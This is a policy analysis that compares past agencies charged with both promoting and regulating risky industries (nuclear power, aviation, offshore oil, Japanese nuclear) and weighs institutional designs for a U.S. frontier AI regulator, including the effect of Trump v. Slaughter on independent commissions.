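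## What happened when earlier agencies both promoted and regulated an industry?

The United States and Japan have several times made one agency responsible for both promoting a risky industry and keeping it safe. In four well-known cases, offshore oil, aviation, and nuclear power in the United States and nuclear power in Japan, the government later cut or split the agency's duties, three times after a disaster. These cases lend some support to critics of Commerce's dual role, but serious safety failures also happened after agencies no longer had to promote the industry.

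### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the American nuclear weapons program in 1947. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to both encourage the industry and regulate its safety, according to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates the industry. J. Samuel Walker writes in a history for the NRC that the AEC put most of its attention and money into weapons and promotion.

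In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. Safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) doubted that anybody knew enough to run it safely. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that favors more nuclear power, the AEC withheld their report from the responsible committee in Congress and from the governor of Michigan. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was under review. The AEC then issued a conditional construction permit. Ten years later the reactor partly melted down, without injuring anyone.

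The AEC tried to separate its two jobs internally. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963. But the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and safety, and critics continued to attack the rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting as too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters of nuclear power wanted a split as much as its critics did. Nuclear power frightened people, so the industry had its own reasons to want a regulator they trusted. The AEC itself had asked for a split in 1973.

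In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress found that separating licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) other functions was in the public interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent five-member body, took over licensing when it opened on January 19, 1975. The AEC's other work went to a research agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

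Two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a serious fire while checking for air leaks with a lit candle, according to the NRC. The AEC had licensed that plant, so the fire is poor evidence about the new agency. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is stronger evidence against it. A presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. It also found that the NRC's five commissioners did not really manage the agency, and recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, which would have made the NRC's leadership more like a department's.

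### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the head of a new aviation agency to regulate safety and to "encourage and foster" civil aviation. The agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has belonged to the Department of Transportation since 1967.

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators badly, and they started a fire in the cargo hold. Accident investigators partly blamed the FAA. After a similar fire in 1988, they had urged it to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type, but it declined, partly because of the cost to airlines. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had also suggested making the fast-growing airline requalify for its certificate. Officials defended ValuJet's safety in the days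 after the crash, then grounded it in June.

That October, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority. It also amended the clause that told the administrator to encourage the development of "civil aeronautics and air commerce", changing "air commerce" to "safety of air commerce". The members who negotiated the final bill said they did not expect the FAA to change its organization or functions, and that they mainly wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, quotes the amended clause as an example of a law that still requires an agency to pursue both growth and safety.

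Fatal crashes of American airliners became very rare over the next two decades, but it is hard to credit a two-word change with much of that. Better training, equipment and sharing of safety data surely mattered more.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this kind of work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. Boeing made the software more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials did not know. A House committee's investigation cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with delegated duties reported undue pressure.

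The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the certification itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress had also pushed it to delegate more, most recently in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was basically sound.

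In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not put back the bolts that held it. Investigators again found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight.

None of these failures depended on the FAA having a duty to promote aviation. The FAA knew less than Boeing and relied on Boeing's staff for the expertise it lacked. Commerce could come to rely on IVOs in much the same way.

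### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to fix problems caused by splitting responsibility for offshore oil and gas between two of its bureaus. One of them, the Geological Survey, was a scientific agency that collected royalties so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. The two bureaus also fought over jurisdiction. Interior Secretary James Watt made the new MMS responsible for collecting the revenue, leasing offshore tracts to oil companies, and regulating the safety of their drilling. The reorganization was popular at the time, according to Carrigan's 2012 dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*.

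On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because its missions conflicted. The department's inspector general had found that staff in one Louisiana office accepted meals, tickets and hunting trips from oil companies until 2007. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that revenue and production had taken priority over safety at MMS, and that the agency lacked the money, training and experience to keep up with deepwater drilling.

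Carrigan, a professor of public policy, disputes much of the usual account. He finds little sign that collecting revenue weakened safety regulation, because different people did the two jobs in different places. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. If anything, the separation went too far, and the auditors in Colorado had trouble getting what they needed from the offshore staff.

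Leasing and safety were much closer together, and Carrigan accepts that this could create a conflict. But he argues that politicians decided how MMS resolved it. From 1982 to 1993, congressional hearings at which MMS officials testified covered safety and the environment slightly more often than exploration and leasing. From 1998 to 2009, MMS officials testified at 35 hearings, not counting budget hearings, of which 13 dealt with the environment and none with regulation. Both parties and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. A few weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

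*Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's blog post, similarly argues that when MMS sped up drilling permits, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected.

Carrigan's evidence is strong on revenue but less conclusive on leasing. Any regulator would have felt political pressure to allow drilling. But an agency that also sells the leases has more reason to welcome that pressure, and a separate regulator might have resisted a little longer.

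Interior gave revenue collection to a new office in October 2010 and divided leasing and safety between two bureaus a year later. It also required companies to follow safety management practices that had been voluntary under MMS. But all three successor agencies answered to the interior secretary. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, the bureau loosened well control rules it had written in response to the spill.

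### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001 within its industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and described the safety agency as captured by the industry. It found that since 2006 the agency and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. The agency did not make the company act. It also knew of measures the NRC had required after the September 11 attacks to help plants cope with a loss of power, but did not pass them on to Japanese companies.

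The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the authority is attached to the Environment Ministry instead of the industry ministry. It wrote stricter rules and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

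Of the four cases, Japan's is the clearest example of stricter regulation after a split. The disaster probably explains much of the change, since any Japanese regulator would have been tougher after three meltdowns. A 2023 law returned some control to the industry ministry by moving the limit on how long reactors may operate from the nuclear authority's statute to one the ministry administers. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the accompanying changes to the safety rules.

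### What comparative research adds

Biber, a law professor, predicts that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure, even when their staff are not corrupt or captured and sincerely want what Congress wants. He draws on economic models of an employee with several tasks. If the employer can measure one task accurately and another only roughly, and work on one makes the other harder, the employee will concentrate on the task that can be measured well. His main example is the US Forest Service, which critics have long accused of favoring timber over wildlife. The agency can count timber but often can't count wildlife.

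Frontier AI fits this theory well. Suppose a department can approve a $2 billion export deal now or delay it for three months to test a model that has a 1 in 500 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The tests might well be worth the delay, but in 499 cases out of 500, officials would have delayed a large sale with no visible benefit.

Economists and political scientists most often propose splitting the agency, but Biber thinks this remedy has limited use. Some goals are too interdependent to separate, and somebody must coordinate the new agencies after a split. He suggests that a second agency could instead comment on the first one's decisions or have the power to block them. For example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that might threaten an endangered species. Such arrangements can lead to delay and lawsuits. A similar rule for AI could require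 Commerce to get another department's consent before rejecting an IVO's warning about a model.

Carrigan tested the effect of combined duties across a much larger group of agencies. From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office rated nearly every federal program. He matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and used the part of each rating that measured whether a program met its goals. He also used staff surveys from 2006 and 2008.

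| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The agencies with combined duties scored about 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and political leaning, and also when he compared agencies within the same department. Confusion about goals explained only part of the gap.

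These agencies did about equally badly at both kinds of work, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on the rest. That is surprising if they usually sacrifice regulation to their other work. The result also seems to contradict Biber, but the ratings depended on goals that officials could assess. A safety program could meet all its inspection targets while neglecting the risk of a rare disaster that nobody knew how to measure.

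The ratings have other weaknesses. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that the executive branch was grading its own programs, and that a high score does not mean an agency's rules were good. More conservative agencies also scored higher, with a difference in leaning like that between the Labor and Interior departments corresponding to about 11 points. Only 11 agencies were solely regulators. The study compares different agencies rather than one agency before and after a split, so it cannot show that dividing an agency would raise its score. Congress may have given mixed duties to agencies with harder jobs.

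*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), a later article, is more relevant to Commerce. It finds that agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position are less sure of their agency's priorities. A department would have this problem if it helped an AI company sell its model abroad and also decided whether to halt that model, but not if it regulated banks and forecast the weather.

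Carrigan still does not conclude that governments should always separate the functions, because combining them can be better when the people doing each job need to work closely together. The failures before 1982 suggest that offshore oil required such close work.

### Did separation make nuclear regulation too strict?

Many supporters of nuclear power now think the 1974 split went too far. The NRC did not approve construction of any new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. In their view, a regulator with no stake in nuclear power will keep adding requirements until nobody can afford to build.

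Biber's theory suggests that an agency that only regulates a technology can neglect its benefits, just as one that also promotes it can neglect safety. The public would blame the NRC for a meltdown, but hardly anyone would blame it for the pollution from a coal plant that kept running because a company gave up on a reactor.

Regulation is only part of the explanation, though. Orders for American reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Companies also had trouble building reactors even with a license. The two reactors in Georgia that the NRC approved in 2012 took more than a decade to finish, about seven years longer than planned, and cost over $30 billion.

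*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to say in its mission statement that licensing should not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear technology. The next year, President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines for its decisions, with a maximum of 18 months for new reactors. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, objects that the new mission revives the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that led to the end of the AEC.

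Despite this objection, weighing a technology's benefits is different from having a duty to promote its industry. A regulator that considers the benefits of a reactor can still reject it if the dangers are greater. The AEC had a duty to make the industry succeed, so every rejection counted as a failure at half of its civilian job. Congress could tell an AI regulator to weigh the benefits of a model, as the FRONTIER Act does, without also asking it to increase sales.

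### What carries over to AI

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they exaggerate how often combined duties lead to disaster. Regulators with narrower duties fail too. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no monetary policy to protect, but it did no better than the Federal Reserve at stopping Lehman Brothers from hiding its debts before the bank collapsed in 2008. Carrigan's data on 144 agencies are a better guide to the typical effect, and they suggest that agencies with combined duties generally perform worse, but not disastrously.

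The cases also differ from AI in ways that could make a conflict between promotion and regulation more or less harmful. The AEC and the Japanese agency regulated power plants that took years to build, which gave outsiders time to object, whereas an AI developer can release a new model every few months. But the AEC was promoting an industry that might not have survived without government help. The leading AI companies can raise enormous sums on their own, so their industry would probably grow even if Commerce did less to help it.

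Separating promotion from regulation is therefore a sensible precaution, but the record does not show that it prevents catastrophes by itself. At the FAA and MMS, a shortage of technical staff and pressure from politicians caused much of the harm, and both problems can persist in a new agency. A split can also do harm when the separated staff need each other. CAISI's tests, for instance, are useful both for writing standards that help companies sell their models and for deciding whether a model is safe. Separating the testers from the standards writers could recreate some of the problems that led to the creation of MMS.

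The case for separation is strongest for the decision to halt a model, which requires good test results but not the help of people who sell American AI abroad. Separate offices may not be enough, as the AEC found after 1963, when its regulators had their own building but the same commissioners decided on both safety and promotion. The FRONTIER Act would likewise give the under secretary a separate office but leave both emergency orders and export promotion to the secretary.

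## Would an independent agency answer the objections?

An independent agency could take AI oversight away from officials who also promote AI exports and subsidize chip factories. Until recently, it could also have had protection from a president who disliked its decisions. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of that protection. A new AI commission would therefore still separate regulation from promotion but do much less to limit political control.

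### The case for independence

Long terms and protection from dismissal without cause give commissioners time to learn the subject, and staggering the terms means some experienced members are always in office. CAISI, by contrast, lost two leaders between April and July 2026. Companies planning expensive training runs also benefit if the rules don't change with each administration.

The simplest advantage of an independent agency is its distance from industrial policy. A commission outside Commerce would have no export packages to sell and no shares in Intel to protect. If it also collected its own fees, neither the White House budget office nor Congress could easily cut its funds to punish it for an unpopular decision.

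Senators have proposed such bodies before. In 2022 Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a bill for a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission, and the next year he and Peter Welch of Vermont revised it to cover AI more clearly. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed a commission in July 2023 that would license the largest online platforms. Two months later, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. None of these proposals became law, and in their 2025 bill Blumenthal and Hawley gave the work to the Energy Department instead.

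### Which features resist capture?

An agency can be independent of the president and still give in to industry. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, examined what protects a regulator when nearly all the organized pressure comes from the companies it regulates. She concluded that the traditional features of independence may be necessary but are not enough.

Her main example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Its five commissioners had staggered seven-year terms and protection from dismissal, and they did not have to send their rules to the White House for review. But Congress controlled the budget, which fell by 60% after inflation between 1975 and 1990, while the staff shrank by 41%. The commission, which was responsible for about 10,000 products and more than a million producers and sellers, had to close offices and limit its investigations.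 An AI commission that depended on yearly appropriations could decline in the same way, even if no president dismissed a commissioner.

Fees would help, as they do at the Federal Reserve, which charges its member banks. But fees can backfire if companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could switch between regulators that depended on their fees. Barkow describes how two federal agencies competed for banks by overriding state consumer protection laws. The FRONTIER Act would recreate part of the problem by letting each developer choose which IVO to pay.

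She also recommends requiring technical qualifications for an agency's leaders and limiting their later work for the industry. Such limits would be hard to apply to AI, because a tester barred from working for developers for two years after leaving might have few other employers. Higher government pay could compensate for this. Qualifications are easier to require and would stop a president from choosing a regulator purely for loyalty, though a president can usually find a qualified person who shares the administration's views.

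State attorneys general are another useful check. Because they come from both parties, some will probably be willing to act when the federal government is not. New York's attorney general, for example, brought a case over abuses in mutual fund trading before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted. This supports both the FRONTIER Act's provision for state lawsuits and Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter laws.

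Barkow gives similar weight to an agency's ability to share information. An agency that can publish its findings and testify to Congress without White House clearance can alert the public to a danger that the industry would rather keep quiet. CAISI had no such right in June 2026, when officials told it to pause its reports.

Congress could give almost all these features to a regulator inside Commerce, so they don't really support creating a separate agency. They also work best when they are in place from an agency's creation. *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, points out that her advice does little for an agency that an industry has already captured, and that Congress may take a very long time to reform one. Congress can still include these features from the start for frontier AI, because its main regulator does not exist yet.

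Some scholars whom Barkow cites think independent agencies are easier to capture, because they lack the president's protection when an industry attacks them. An agency that deals with many industries may also resist any one of them more easily. A commission for frontier AI would deal mainly with about five large companies, which would know every commissioner and follow every vote. That is a serious weakness, although a specialized AI office in Commerce would share it.

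### What the White House and the Supreme Court changed

For decades, presidents have made departments send their major rules to a White House office for review. In one set of 12 rules that the Government Accountability Office studied, the review led to significant changes in eight. Presidents exempted independent agencies until February 2025, when Trump ended most of the exemption with Executive Order 14215. The order also requires these agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law, and it lets the White House budget office adjust their spending. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

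An AI commission would therefore have to send the White House its rules on safety frameworks and IVO licenses. Reviews took about a month on average in 2009, which would be about a sixth of the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline. An emergency order against one model is not a rule, so it would not normally go through this review.

A later president could revoke Trump's order, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) will be much harder to reverse. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim that they had neglected their duties. Slaughter sued, relying on a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

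The justices ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues in federal court. The Constitution gives that power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. An AI regulator with the FRONTIER Act's powers would write binding rules and halt models after a hearing, so a law protecting its leaders from dismissal would almost certainly fail in court.

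The decision directly covered only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The justices upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow. Congress could not get around *Slaughter* by placing an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is already there and the Court ruled in 2020 that the president may fire its director at will.

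Commissions' independence was limited even before *Slaughter*. Barkow reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to gain majorities for their party on independent commissions. At that pace, a president who took office in January 2029 would have gained a majority around September 2030. Under *Slaughter*, that president could dismiss every opposing commissioner in the first week.

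Congress also has to consider what would remain if a court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal. The justices have usually cut the invalid clause and kept the rest of the agency. If Congress gave a protected commission the power to halt models, a successful lawsuit could therefore leave that power with a commission the president controls. Taking it back would be hard because, as Justice Gorsuch warned, a president would probably veto the attempt. Congress could prevent this by writing into the law that the power expires if a court strikes down the protection.

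### What protection can Congress still give?

Senate confirmation still gives senators some influence over whom the president chooses. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members present before it acts, or to decide by more than a simple majority.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to issue a final order against a model. At least one member of the other party would have to agree, so the president's party could not single out a disfavored company by itself. If the president fired both minority members, the remaining three could not issue any final orders. A president who wanted to use the power would therefore have a reason to keep them, but one who wanted no regulation could stop the commission's work by firing them.

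The National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases after Trump fired one of them. A bill could limit the harm from such a shortage by letting the chair issue a short provisional order alone and requiring four votes only for the final order.

*Slaughter* leaves Congress more room to protect model testers from removal. The justices did not decide whether Congress may protect inferior officers. An older exception allowed protection for inferior officers who had limited duties and made no policy, although its future is now uncertain. CAISI's director fits that exception better than the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, who would write binding rules.

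The opinion also distinguishes executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its own work. A testing body that measured models and reported to Congress might qualify, much as the Government Accountability Office does. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. But Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and forcing a developer to hand over a model might count. Relying on voluntary access or letting the attorney general enforce the testers' requests would be safer.

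### The case for a department

*Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001) makes the best-known argument for presidential control of agencies. Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House, argued that a president's direction can make the bureaucracy more accountable and more energetic. Voters know who the president is, but few could name a commissioner. Because presidents answer to a national electorate, they also have more reason to consider the general public than a legislator with a few large employers in one district. If a regulator ignored a warning and a model then caused a disaster, voters could punish the president's party at the next election.

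The argument for presidential control is stronger for general rules than for orders against individual companies. Elected officials have a good claim to decide how much risk society should accept for the benefits of AI. An order to halt one company's model is more like a court case, and Kagan thought presidents should stay out of formal hearings of that kind. Now a justice, she joined the dissent in *Slaughter* even though the majority quoted her article. Her two positions are compatible because presidential control can be good policy without the Constitution requiring it.

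Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) replies that White House control can push aside both an agency's expertise and the law Congress passed. It argues that nobody in the White House knows as much about air pollution as the agency's own experts. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a good example for AI, since CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

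A department also has practical advantages in an emergency. A secretary can act without waiting for a vote, as Lutnick did three days after Anthropic released its models. Commerce already works with intelligence agencies and employs CAISI's testers and the staff who enforce export controls. A new commission would need time to build similar relationships and staff.

These advantages are smaller than they first appear. The SEC is a commission, but its rules let one member act for the others in urgent matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has staff with security clearances and receives intelligence about threats to reactors. New agencies can also take over staff from existing ones. The nuclear commission opened 100 days after the law that created it, largely because it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open, with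 staff and powers drawn from several agencies.

The main risk of giving a department this authority is that political loyalty will decide who runs the regulator and which companies receive orders. The White House reportedly forced Collin Burns out of CAISI after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. A secretary who wants to keep the job also has a reason to avoid issuing orders against the president's friends.

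A commission used to offer some protection against this, but ABA Journal describes the FTC dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace independent agencies' leaders with loyalists. Minority commissioners can still publish dissents, which Barkow values as a warning to Congress and the public, but only while the president leaves them in office.

### Designs in between

Congress could create a stand-alone executive agency like the Environmental Protection Agency. It would not promote AI exports, and the president could dismiss its administrator, so *Slaughter* would not threaten it. But pressure to help the industry could still come from the White House, as it did over Nvidia's H200 chips.

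A separate bureau within Commerce could have much of an independent agency's autonomy if the secretary had no authority over its decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is a good model because, by law, its members do not take direction from other Energy Department officials. The energy secretary can propose rules and set deadlines for FERC to act on them, but the commission decides whether to adopt them. An AI bureau built this way would need a Senate-confirmed head with the power to issue emergency orders.

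This would go further than the Atomic Energy Commission's internal separation of its two jobs. The secretary could still lobby the president against a halt, but would have to persuade someone else rather than make the decision.

A supervised industry body could have more technical knowledge than either an executive department or an independent agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. A frontier AI version would have only a few large members, each with enormous influence over it. The government would also have to keep the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

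The last option is to divide power between an agency that tests models and one that decides what to do about them. Aviation already works this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to follow them. Congress made the board fully separate from the Transportation Department in 1975.

Aviation officials can reject the safety board's advice, as they did before the ValuJet fire, but the public can see what investigators asked for. If CAISI had to publish a short conclusion about every model it tested, the public could also see when a secretary ignored a warning. Separating the testers from the officials who make the decisions would not guarantee the testers' jobs, though. Trump fired a Democratic member of the safety board in May 2025.

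| Design | Expertise | Distance from promotion | Speed | Accountability | Legal durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, under the July FRONTIER Act | Medium: CAISI is in the department, but the regulator need not consult it | Low: the secretary controls both emergency orders and export promotion | High: one person decides | Medium: voters can blame the president, but much of the evidence may stay secret | Medium: emergency orders are well founded, but the under secretary's appointment is open to challenge |
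| Independent commission | Medium: long terms would help, but it must build a staff | High: it has no duty to promote AI | Medium: it needs votes, unless one member can act first | Medium: dissents are public, but members share the blame | Low: protection from dismissal would probably fail |
| Stand-alone executive agency | Medium: it could inherit CAISI but must build the rest | High: it is outside Commerce | High, once it has staff: one person decides | High: the administrator answers directly to the president | High: the president can dismiss the administrator |
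| Separate bureau in Commerce, like FERC | High: CAISI and BIS are close by | Medium: the secretary cannot overrule it, but can lobby the president | High, if it has a single head | High: one official is clearly responsible | High: the president can dismiss its head |
| Supervised industry body | High: it can match industry pay | Low: developers would fund and influence it | Medium: it can test quickly, but the government must approve its orders | Low: voters have little control over it | Medium: it depends on real government review |
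| Separate tester and decider | High: the tester can specialize | Medium: the tester has no stake in sales, but the decider might | Medium: passing on the evidence takes time | High: published findings reveal an ignored warning | Medium: an advisory tester is lawful, but protecting its leaders is untested |

Congress could combine the two most promising designs. A FERC-style bureau in Commerce would decide whether to halt a model, and CAISI would separately test models and publish its conclusions. The secretary would keep the export programs but lose the power to issue emergency orders. The government could set this up faster than a new agency, because most of the people already work for Commerce.

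Even this arrangement could not stop a president determined to protect or punish a particular company. Under *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot give anyone the power to halt a model and also shield that person from dismissal. But Congress can make interference more visible by requiring the bureau's head to explain in writing any decision to reject CAISI's findings. Developers could use that explanation in court, and state attorneys general could use it to decide whether to bring their own cases.
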